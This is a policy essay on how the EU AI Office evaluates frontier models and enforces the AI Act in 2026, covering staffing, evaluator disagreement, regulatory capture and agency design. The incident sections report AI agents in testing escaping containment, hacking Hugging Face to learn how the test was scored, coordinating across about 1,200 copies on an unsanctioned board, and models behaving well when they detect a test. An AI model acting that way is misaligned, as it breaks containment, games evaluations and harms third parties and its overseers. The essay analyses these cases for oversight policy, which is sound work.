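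A supervisor can also do better than counting votes, because finding a danger is stronger evidence than failing to find one. A team that gets a model to break into a test network can show the other teams how to repeat the result. Suppose that any alarm leads to a joint re-examination, which dismisses 80% of false alarms and 5% of true ones. If the teams' errors are independent, a dangerous model then passes 7.6% of the time and a safe one stays blocked 5.4% of the time, both better than for a single evaluator. The exact numbers are invented, but demonstrations make it likely that re-examination would dismiss a far larger share of false alarms than of true ones. The EMA's two lead teams work somewhat similarly, first separately and then together.

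### How often evaluators disagree

National AI institutes have tested the same model separately at least once. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, on ordinary benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
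|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after checking | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics came from differences in how long the model could write and how the software extracted its answers. The teams found this only because they shared their code and read the transcripts together. If Singapore had worked alone, it could have underestimated the model without knowing it. For the reading test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions, and the Americans spent extra time improving theirs. The highest score is usually the most informative in a safety test, because a determined user will also look for the instructions that work best. Averaging the three scores would have understated what the model could do.

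These were easy tests with known answers, so they reveal little about how often institutes would disagree about a dangerous capability. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise that came closer to testing this. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two models on hacking exercises, starting from the same settings and then varying them. Most of the changes made little difference. But on one benchmark of 79 tasks, about half were solved on some attempts and not on others under identical conditions. Two evaluators who each ran such a test once could easily disagree by chance.

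Uncertainty can be just as large within one organisation. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's estimate of the longest tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could complete ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest problems, so few remained that could show its limit. A second team would have had the same difficulty with the same problems, but could have narrowed the range with harder ones.

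Evaluators also disagree about what counts as safe behaviour. In another part of the 2025 exercise, people and AI judges assessed whether agents had handled fraud and private information safely. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people counted this as a failure, but some AI judges did not. Human assessors sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. More testing won't settle such questions, so someone has to decide what agents may do.

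### Mistakes that evaluators share

AI judges are a plausible source of shared error because many teams use them to save time. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that one judge passed 92.3% of the episodes that the benchmark's own scoring had failed. If three authorities used this judge, their agreement would provide almost no evidence.

A low limit on computing power can have the same effect. AISI built a simulated network attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. One team with 30 million tokens might discover that a model can do it, but three teams splitting that budget equally would each have 10 million and miss it. The 2025 hacking exercise started with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Seah and colleagues found that doubling it hardly helped the two models they tested, but AISI's later results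 suggest that the same limit would lead evaluators to badly underestimate newer models.

The models can also cause shared errors. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. In the 2025 exercise, an agent that created a fake identity described the task as a simulation. If several teams use similar artificial tests, a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass all of them.

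Having many participants does not guarantee independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members of the institutes' network in its three published joint exercises. In each one, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them and used its own scoring method. There is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice this had little control over the tools. The EU could end up with a similar arrangement if national experts supplied test questions to a central team but couldn't run models or publish their own findings.

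AISI (2026) reports that the network completed its first shared guide to good practice in 2026. Common methods would help institutes avoid accidental errors like the one in Singapore's first mathematics score. But if a guide recommends too few tokens or an unreliable AI judge, every institute that follows it will make the same mistake.

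## The EU's capacity to evaluate models and its first use in 2026

The EU relies on one small central team to check the most capable models. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Less than two months later, the Office had to start enforcing the rules for model providers, just after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

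### The AI Office's evaluators

Counts of the team vary with who is included. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in late July. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) reports in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* that the EU expanded the Office on 31 July with a 38-person enforcement team. The number of people working on models roughly doubled if those were all new posts, but hardly changed if 38 was the size of the whole team after the expansion.

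The AI Office's team is well below the size that some outsiders recommend. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a study by Pour Demain, a non-profit that wants stricter enforcement. Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Its aim gives it a reason to choose a high number, but 160 is still less than a fifth of the European Medicines Agency's staff.

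The UK's AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. It does not impose fines or prepare legal cases, so more of its staff can run experiments. The American testing centre, CAISI, is part of the national standards institute and, like the British institute, has worked through agreements with companies. The AI Office has stronger legal powers than the British institute but fewer people to test models.

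The AI Office can get some outside help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, including tests for loss of control and for models' ability to help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Contractors can build and run tests, but the Office's staff still have to choose the tests, judge the results and defend them if the provider goes to court.

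The Scientific Panel adds expertise but little labour. It has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, most of them work in academia and no more than three can come from any one country. The limit probably makes the panel more acceptable to governments, but it could exclude a fourth good candidate from a country with many specialists. Since the members have other jobs, they are better placed to spot a problem or criticise a test than to spend three months running one.

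The panel also started late. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own full powers began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). It didn't appoint the members until June 2026, so no panel existed to send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

### National authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would apply the AI Act, including one to act as the single contact point for the public and the other countries. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. More countries may have done so since. According to a summary by OPI, the Commission still warned in its summer announcement about the start of enforcement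 that the result would also depend on countries designating their authorities and giving them enough resources.

The count of notifications is a better measure of administrative delay than of technical ability. A government that hasn't notified the Commission may already have chosen its authority and have staff at work while it waits for parliament to pass the law that gives the authority its powers. Another can send a name and an email address without hiring any engineers.

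Few countries could test a frontier model by themselves. France is the strongest candidate. Its AI institute, INESIA, brings together teams from the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory, and France has its own seat alongside the EU's in the international network of AI institutes. But INESIA is a research and testing body, not a regulator. Spain, by contrast, created a dedicated agency, AESIA, whose main job is to supervise AI systems. Both could contribute staff to a joint evaluation, though probably of different kinds.

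Countries without such bodies can ask the Scientific Panel for support. Under the European Commission's rules for the panel, these requests go through the AI Office, which must check that they are necessary and proportionate and process them promptly. Small authorities without their own experts therefore depend on the AI Office for access to the panel, and the office is itself short of experts.

### Access to restricted models

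In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. European officials might have to protect hospitals and power grids against a kind of model they had never been able to test. Agence Europe reported in June that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. By 10 September ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

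ENISA's job is to help Europe defend its networks. It is separate from the AI Office, though it supports the Commission department that the Office belongs to. Its tests are not a formal evaluation under the AI Act, but they could still be useful to the Office. If ENISA found that a model could break into a common type of hospital software, for example, the Office would know what to ask the provider about.

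Anthropic offered access before the EU had any power to demand it. A company that volunteers access can usually decide which version the tester sees, for how long, and whether the safeguards are on. It is unclear what ENISA agreed to on these points, or whether it may share its results for use in enforcement. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access for an evaluation, and a European Commission regulation requires it to specify the technical means and conditions of that access. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page notes that the regulation also covers how to choose independent experts and protect confidential information. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, so the Commission had the power for eight days without the detailed procedure.

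Cornelißen mentions only ENISA as having access to the two models. If no national authority has access, member states rely mainly on what ENISA and the companies choose to tell them about restricted models' capabilities.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Stan reports that two models were involved, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol, and that they were trying to cheat on the evaluation.

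METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated copies of the models, running as agents, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident" (Law360, *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*), and also informed the AI Office (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). But Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI notified the Office after publishing the post, or if the Office didn't pass the notification on to Parliament. In either case, no European authority discovered the attack itself, and the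 EU depended on OpenAI to say what had happened.

Other incidents suggest this dependence is a problem. OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki in Graz as a message board, and independent researchers reported that agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May.

| Incident | How it became public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it in July | Yes |
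| Wiki in Graz | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | Independent researchers published it on 11 September | None by 18 September |

The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki, according to Cornelißen. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, says OpenAI had not reported it. Perhaps OpenAI sent something after the incident became public that Euractiv didn't count as a proper report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived. The date matters because providers have to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before they confirmed it.

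OpenAI disputes part of the RubyGems account. It says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, it may have had nothing serious to report.

The law defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights, so some escapes may not qualify. Breaking into a company's servers might count as harm to property, but leaving messages on somebody's wiki probably doesn't, even though it is a clear sign that the agents have escaped. Herbosch considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. A supervisor would want to know about the harmless escapes too, since they could show that containment is failing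 before an agent does any damage.

### Who could act

The AI Office was the obvious authority to deal with the Hugging Face break-in, but in July it couldn't yet fine anyone or demand documents. OpenAI's duties to assess risks and report incidents already applied to its newer models, but the Commission only gained the power to enforce them on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't punish it for something that happened before that date, though this would be harder to argue about any weakness in its containment that continued into August.

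Under the AI Act, national authorities could do little more than ask the Commission to act. Even if the agents counted as AI systems, the AI Office would still have been responsible for them since August, because OpenAI developed the model inside them.

Authorities working under other laws might have been able to do more. If the attack exposed personal data, data protection authorities could investigate, with Ireland leading on OpenAI. Police can investigate computer break-ins, but the offence usually requires intent, and it would be difficult to show that anyone at OpenAI intended this one. These laws also deal with the damage done to one victim, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether a developer should run hundreds of hacking agents in an environment that the agents can escape.

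### Testing before release

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. Lawmakers didn't want a university or start-up to need a compliance department to run an experiment. The exemption creates a problem if the experiment is itself dangerous, because agents can attack a real company long before the model goes on sale.

According to 黃, Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing but could apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official thought this had happened here because Hugging Face serves European customers.

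There are at least three ways around the exemption, and they differ in strength:

- The provider's duties mention development. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the development of a model as well as its sale or use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks. A failure to foresee that hacking agents might escape looks like a failure of risk assessment.
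- The model may already have been on the market. The exemption covers activity before that point, so it doesn't obviously protect further tests of a model that customers are using. OpenAI's Sol was a flagship model, and the Commission counts improved versions of one original model as the same model.
- Testing in real-world conditions is outside the exemption. An agent that attacks a real company is certainly in real-world conditions, but the Act uses the term for planned trials of a system, and nobody planned this.

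The first argument seems the strongest, and it is close to what the Commission is reportedly considering. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the argument has a gap, because a company testing an entirely new model that it has never placed on the European market may not yet be a provider with duties under Article 55. European law could therefore apply least to a new model during internal testing, which may be when the model is most dangerous.

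### From the first requests to a possible investigation

The AI Office had used only the mildest of its formal powers by early December.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's powers over model providers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson raises the possibility of recalling models |
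| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| October | The press reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins |
| November | The Commission asks both companies further questions |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations are in preparation |

Reports date the first requests between 24 August and 1 September, but their accounts are consistent. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers and saw the requests arrive, gives 24 August. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that they had been sent that week. The Commission confirmed them at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

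The requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Many had failed to publish the required summary of their training data or to answer informal enquiries. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how they would stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

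Not every developer of an advanced model received a request in August because, Virkkunen explained, the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. In September the Commission still wouldn't say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. Both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc dates these requests to October. If so, the two companies, which had the most alarming incidents, received binding questions about six weeks after companies that were missing copyright paperwork.

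This approach is understandable, because informal contact is quick, takes less staff time, and can produce frank answers from a company that wants to cooperate. It is harder to defend because the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the answers to a formal request have gaps, and gaps in voluntary documents do not meet that condition. The office could still have evaluated a model to investigate a systemic risk.

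Regnier sounded tougher in public. On 11 September he said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was describing what the law allows, not announcing action. The Act doesn't expressly require an evaluation before a recall, but the EU courts would very likely expect strong evidence, and the Commission hadn't yet tested either company's models under its new powers.

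By October the Commission's questions dealt more directly with the incidents. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that they covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In the November round, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

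Both companies had answered two rounds of requests by 24 November. Regnier refused to publish the number of incidents. In early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So four months after its powers began, the Commission had not carried out a formal evaluation, requested a measure or imposed a fine on a model provider. It could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, which would start a case but would not establish that either company broke the law.

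### Is enforcement too slow?

Criticism of Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack began before the Commission had its enforcement powers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained on 30 July that the response "has been silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Senior Commission officials said publicly the next day that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports. This was a public response, but not a forceful one to an attack by several hundred agents.

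A more detailed criticism came in November, in an open letter to EU leaders from three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results.

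The Commission says it is already enforcing the Act. Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced", and an official told Tech Policy Press that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. "Fully enforced" overstated what had been a few weeks of correspondence. Still, preparing a formal case within four months of gaining new powers is fast compared with the years that the Irish data protection authority has often needed. But delays are riskier with AI than in data protection, because a developer may release several stronger and potentially more dangerous models before a case ends.

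### Powers and staff

Central powers made a clear difference in at least one area, questioning providers. Within its first month, the Office put binding questions to more than 30 of them, including some that had ignored informal questions. Under home-country supervision, most of this work would probably have fallen to Ireland. The Office could also ask about incidents across the EU and compare the answers from two companies with similar problems, which is useful when each has an interest in presenting its failure as a freak accident.

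It is harder to show what the staff shortage prevented, but the shortage can't fully explain the lack of a formal evaluation. A unit of 36 people is large enough to test at least one model in four months, and the AI Office had already run hacking tests on two models in the 2025 exercise with the British and Australian institutes. The doubts about the research exemption, the preference for dialogue and the wish to build a case that survives in court are at least equally plausible explanations. Political caution is another possibility.

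More evaluators in Brussels would not necessarily have found the RubyGems incident, because the evidence was on OpenAI's and the registry's computers and testing a released model wouldn't have revealed it. Whistleblowers might have revealed it, and the Office has opened a confidential channel for them. Clearer reporting rules would also help.

The Office's powers are also poorly matched to this kind of accident. For models, it can demand documents and test the model itself, but its power to inspect premises covers only AI systems. Testing Sol would show whether it can break into a network, but not whether OpenAI's test environment was secure in July, who noticed the warning signs, or how quickly anyone stopped the agents. To find that out, the Office needs internal logs and people who can read them. METR had this kind of material for its investigation.

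The shortage probably matters most for checking companies' answers. An official can read a company's claim that it has improved its isolation of dangerous tests in an afternoon, but may need weeks of expert work to verify it. If the Commission opens formal cases, the companies will have the right to see the file and respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings. Two such cases against companies with large legal teams could occupy much of the unit just as new models arrive that it ought to be testing.

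## The independence and accountability of a central supervisor

Political caution is one possible reason the AI Office had not formally evaluated a model by December 2026. The Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and wants more investment in European AI. An independent agency would be less tied to those interests, but EU law limits how much an agency may decide for itself.

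### The AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Office belongs to DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, point out that it has no legal personality, so it is not legally separate from the Commission. It prepares binding decisions, but the Commission adopts them. DG CNECT's management plan guides the Office's priorities and resources. The AI Act requires member states to give their authorities enough money and staff, but contains no such rule for the AI Office.

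The Commission decision that created the Office in January 2024 also directs it to support the swift development of trustworthy AI and the EU's competitiveness. The agenda of the AI Board, where the Office meets member states, similarly mixes promotion with supervision. Uuk reports that one Board meeting in November 2026 covered both industrial use of AI and the enforcement of prohibitions.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which will directly supervise 40 financial groups, is a useful comparison.

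| | AI Office | AMLA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Part of the Commission | Separate EU agency |
| Who imposes fines | The Commission | The agency's Executive Board |
| Leadership | Commission officials | A chair and five independent full-time members |
| Funding | The Commission's budget | Partly fees from the firms it supervises |
| Trade and industrial policy | In the same institution | Outside the agency |

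The Commission has some independence because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. This protects the AI Office from pressure from the French or Irish government, but not from the Commission's own interest in a trade deal.

### Pressure in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 dozens of European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, including its rules on models. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause, and the model rules began to apply in August. In November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems because, it said, technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. That was true, so the delay doesn't prove that the Commission gave in to the companies, though they got part of what they had asked for.

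The American government pressed harder on the EU's other digital laws. According to Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), Washington openly demanded concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, called this blackmail. The Commission says its digital rules are not part of trade negotiations. But it suspended work on a digital levy in 2021 after American pressure, and in 2024 it dropped sovereignty requirements from a planned certificate for cloud services after another threat.

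This record shows that the Commission sometimes changes policy under trade pressure, but it is weaker evidence about enforcement. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, found no proof that the Commission had enforced its digital laws incorrectly, and noted that the Commission ruled against X in December 2025. It is also hard to prove that an authority should have opened a case, because outsiders rarely see the evidence.

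Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* that Italy, Germany and other governments tried to limit the AI Office's new powers in early 2026 for a different reason: they feared for their own national authorities.

The conflict between the Commission's roles has grown since the break-in at Hugging Face. By November the Commission was seeking a global agreement on AI, which needs American support, while questioning two American developers about their safety failures. It might treat the developers leniently to help the talks. Bruegel also warns that the Commission could instead punish foreign companies too harshly in order to make Europe less dependent on them.

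### Capture at the centre and in national bodies

Regulatory capture means a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971. A decision may be worth millions to one firm and a few cents to each member of the public, so the firm has much more reason to pay for influence. Capture doesn't require bribery, since officials who hear mainly from companies may start to see problems as the companies do.

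The cost of influence depends on how many authorities a company has to win over. Suppose, for illustration, that winning over a typical national authority costs €2 million and winning over the Commission costs €20 million. If each of 27 national authorities can act on its own market, the company has to win over all of them, which costs €54 million. Under home-country supervision it needs only one and can choose the cheapest, so it pays €2 million or less. Central supervision, at €20 million, falls in between as long as the Commission is harder to influence than one small authority. It probably is, because rival companies, campaigners, journalists and 27 governments all watch the Commission.

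Research doesn't settle whether central or national supervisors are easier to capture. In 2000 the economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee compared local and national capture in a theoretical model and found that either could be worse. Bruegel cites a study in which American regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement against banks that lobbied them, but the study doesn't compare levels of government. A central body can also serve local interests. Another study found that competition authorities reviewed mergers more favourably in the districts of members of Congress who oversaw those authorities.

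Staff moving to and from industry are a problem at both levels. Few people can evaluate advanced models, and developers pay far better than governments. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the Office's difficulty in building its team to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all member states. An official who hopes to work for a developer may not want to antagonize it, although a reputation for thoroughness can also help an official get hired. EU rules require officials to declare new jobs for two years after leaving, and in principle bar senior ones from lobbying their former colleagues for a year. The study of American bank supervisors found no support for the idea that the revolving door causes leniency, so I wouldn't put much weight on this concern without evidence from AI supervision.

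Dependence on providers for access is probably less serious for a central supervisor. An evaluator that companies can shut out has to stay on good terms with them, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. The Commission still relies on the provider's engineers to explain the model and find the right logs. It also deals repeatedly with the same few companies, which is a reason to rotate staff, as the European Central Bank does, although rotation is hard with a team of 36.

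The clearest argument against home-country supervision is the weight that one large firm can have in its home country. No company matters as much to the EU as a whole as Meta does to Ireland. The Commission might still favour Mistral, because Europe has so few developers of its own.

Legal independence helps only if authorities are also independent in practice. Mattioli (2023) found in *EU institutional design of Member States' authorities responsible for medicinal products* that EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent, but not national medicines agencies when they authorise products. The AI Act requires national authorities to be independent. However, two studies of competition authorities cited by Bruegel found that legal independence stopped improving enforcement where governments kept control in practice.

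A company seems most likely to capture its supervisor when a small country supervises it for the rest of the EU. The Commission is more exposed to pressure from foreign governments because it has trade interests that a national AI authority doesn't have.

### What the Court of Justice lets an agency decide

The main legal limit on EU agencies, the Meroni doctrine, dates from 1958. The High Authority, a predecessor of the Commission, had left outside bodies to run a scrap metal scheme, and the Italian steel company Meroni sued. The Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", under its own supervision and subject to court review. It couldn't hand over discretion so wide that the other body would be making economic policy. In the *Romano* case of 1981, the Court added that an administrative body without a basis in the treaty couldn't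 adopt acts with the force of law.

Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, argues that lawmakers and judges have gradually weakened these limits. The most important change came in 2014, when the UK lost a challenge to a power the EU had given its securities regulator, ESMA, after the financial crisis. ESMA could restrict short selling in an emergency, which meant limiting investors' ability to sell shares they didn't own in the hope of profiting when the price fell. The UK had argued that this power gave ESMA too much political discretion.

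The Court relied on the limits in the law. As its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2014), explains, ESMA could act only if:

- there was a threat to financial markets or stability with effects across borders;
- national authorities had done nothing, or not enough;
- it had considered side effects, such as harm to the efficiency of markets, and consulted the EU's board for systemic risk;
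- it reviewed the measure at least every three months.

*Limits of agencification in the European Union* criticises the ruling as too lenient and says it left the scope of agencies' powers unclear.

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, arranged the sale of Banco Popular to Santander for one euro. The Commission approved the plan less than an hour later. Investors argued that the agency had made the real decision. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that they could challenge only the Commission's approval, because the technical and political parts of such a plan are inseparable. Simoncini concludes that there are now two models. An agency can act alone within strict conditions, like ESMA, or share the decision with the Commission, but it isn't clear when each model applies.

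An independent AI agency could probably do most of the AI Office's work, but giving it some tasks would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than giving it others.

| Task | Could an agency do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and test models | Very likely, since this is technical work |
| Find a breach and fine the provider | Probably, if the law sets clear criteria |
| Decide which models carry systemic risk | Probably for a fixed computing threshold, less clearly for case-by-case decisions |
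| Restrict or recall a widely used model | Perhaps, under narrow conditions like ESMA's |

Recalls are the hardest case, because they mean weighing a danger against the losses of every business that uses the model. Giving the Commission the final decision would be the safest solution legally, but it would bring back political influence in the cases where a foreign government is likely to press hardest. The alternative is for lawmakers to define in advance which dangers justify a recall, which is difficult when a new model may be dangerous in ways nobody expected.

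### The case for and against an agency

When they first worked on the AI Act, Parliament's lead negotiators proposed an AI Office that would have been close to an agency. It would have had its own legal personality, funding and staff, and would have answered to Parliament and the Council, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*. In October 2025 ministers from 13 countries discussed a single EU digital regulator.

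Bruegel uses a simple game to show how an agency could resist trade threats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the EU gains 3 from enforcement and the US loses 2, while in a trade war the EU loses 5 and the US loses 4. If the US is certain to retaliate, the Commission gets 3 − 5 = −2 by enforcing and 0 by giving in, so it gives in. An agency that ignores trade will enforce anyway. The US then loses 2 if it accepts this and 6 if it retaliates, so it does better not to retaliate.

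An independent agency would help the EU resist US pressure only if the US believes that European leaders can't influence it. In January 2026 the US threatened the UK over Ofcom's investigation of X, even though the British government doesn't control Ofcom's investigations. A foreign government could also demand a change in the law or the agency's budget, both of which the Commission would still propose. An agency would make giving in slower and more visible, which is useful, but less so than the game suggests.

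Some supporters want the agency to do more than supervise. Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, hopes it will strengthen risk assessment and serve the EU's technological sovereignty. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, in *The case for an EU AI Agency*, wants it to support small innovators. An agency with these aims would again be promoting the industry it supervises.

Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but not yet for the AI Act. The AI rules are still changing, and Bruegel wants the people who enforce them to stay close to those who rewrite them. I find this argument only partly convincing, because the EU's financial agencies already draft technical rules for the Commission to adopt.

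A stronger objection is that a new agency would take years to set up. The Commission proposed the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in 2021, lawmakers created it in 2024, and it should be fully operational around 2028. If the Commission proposed an AI agency straight after its 2029 review and the process again took seven years, the agency would be fully operational around 2036. In the meantime, the move to a new agency could disrupt a very small team of evaluators. A fee on model providers, like the one the Commission charges the largest platforms, would be quicker to introduce. It would pay for more staff but wouldn't protect them from political pressure.

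### Checks on central decisions

Providers have fairly strong rights. Article 94, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, gives them the safeguards of the EU's general product-surveillance law. The authority must give its reasons, explain how to appeal and normally allow at least ten working days for a response before it decides. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can ask the EU courts to annul the decision.

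People who think the Commission is too lenient have much weaker rights in court. Someone who isn't the addressee of a decision must usually show "individual concern", meaning that the decision affects them almost as specifically as it affects the addressee. *From Integration to Exclusion* (2019), a study of court review in medicines law, calls it improbable at best that competitors or consumer groups could show this for a medicine's authorisation. The same treaty rule applies to AI. If the Commission accepted weak promises from a developer, a hospital worried about cyberattacks probably couldn't sue, but a member state could, because governments don't have to show individual concern.

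To challenge a Commission decision, even a government would need to know the reasons for it. Novelli and colleagues warn that the AI Office's advice to the Commission is opaque, which could make appeals less effective.

Parliament can ask written and oral questions, which the Commission has to answer. Parliament can also set up an inquiry, as its Socialist group reportedly requested in November 2025 over the Digital Services Act. It can't order the Commission to test a model, and its strongest sanction, a vote of censure, removes all the commissioners. Few members would vote for that over one AI case. The Scientific Panel's alerts and national authorities' requests don't oblige the Commission to act either.

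### Astellas Pharma and shared decisions

Court review becomes harder when several authorities share a decision. The Astellas Pharma case concerned the cancer drug bendamustine. Germany authorised one version, Ribomustin, in 2005, and France authorised a later one, Levact, in 2010. For some years after an authorisation, makers of generic copies can't rely on the original company's trial data.

Helm, a rival of Astellas, applied to sell a generic version of Astellas's drug Levact in several countries, with Denmark leading the assessment. Levact's protection had expired by Denmark's count, which started in 2005, but Astellas said it ran from 2010. After Finland authorised the generic on the basis of the Danish report, Astellas sued there. The Finnish agency and several governments replied that it should have sued in Denmark. But Astellas hadn't been a party to the procedure and couldn't see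 the documents until it was over.

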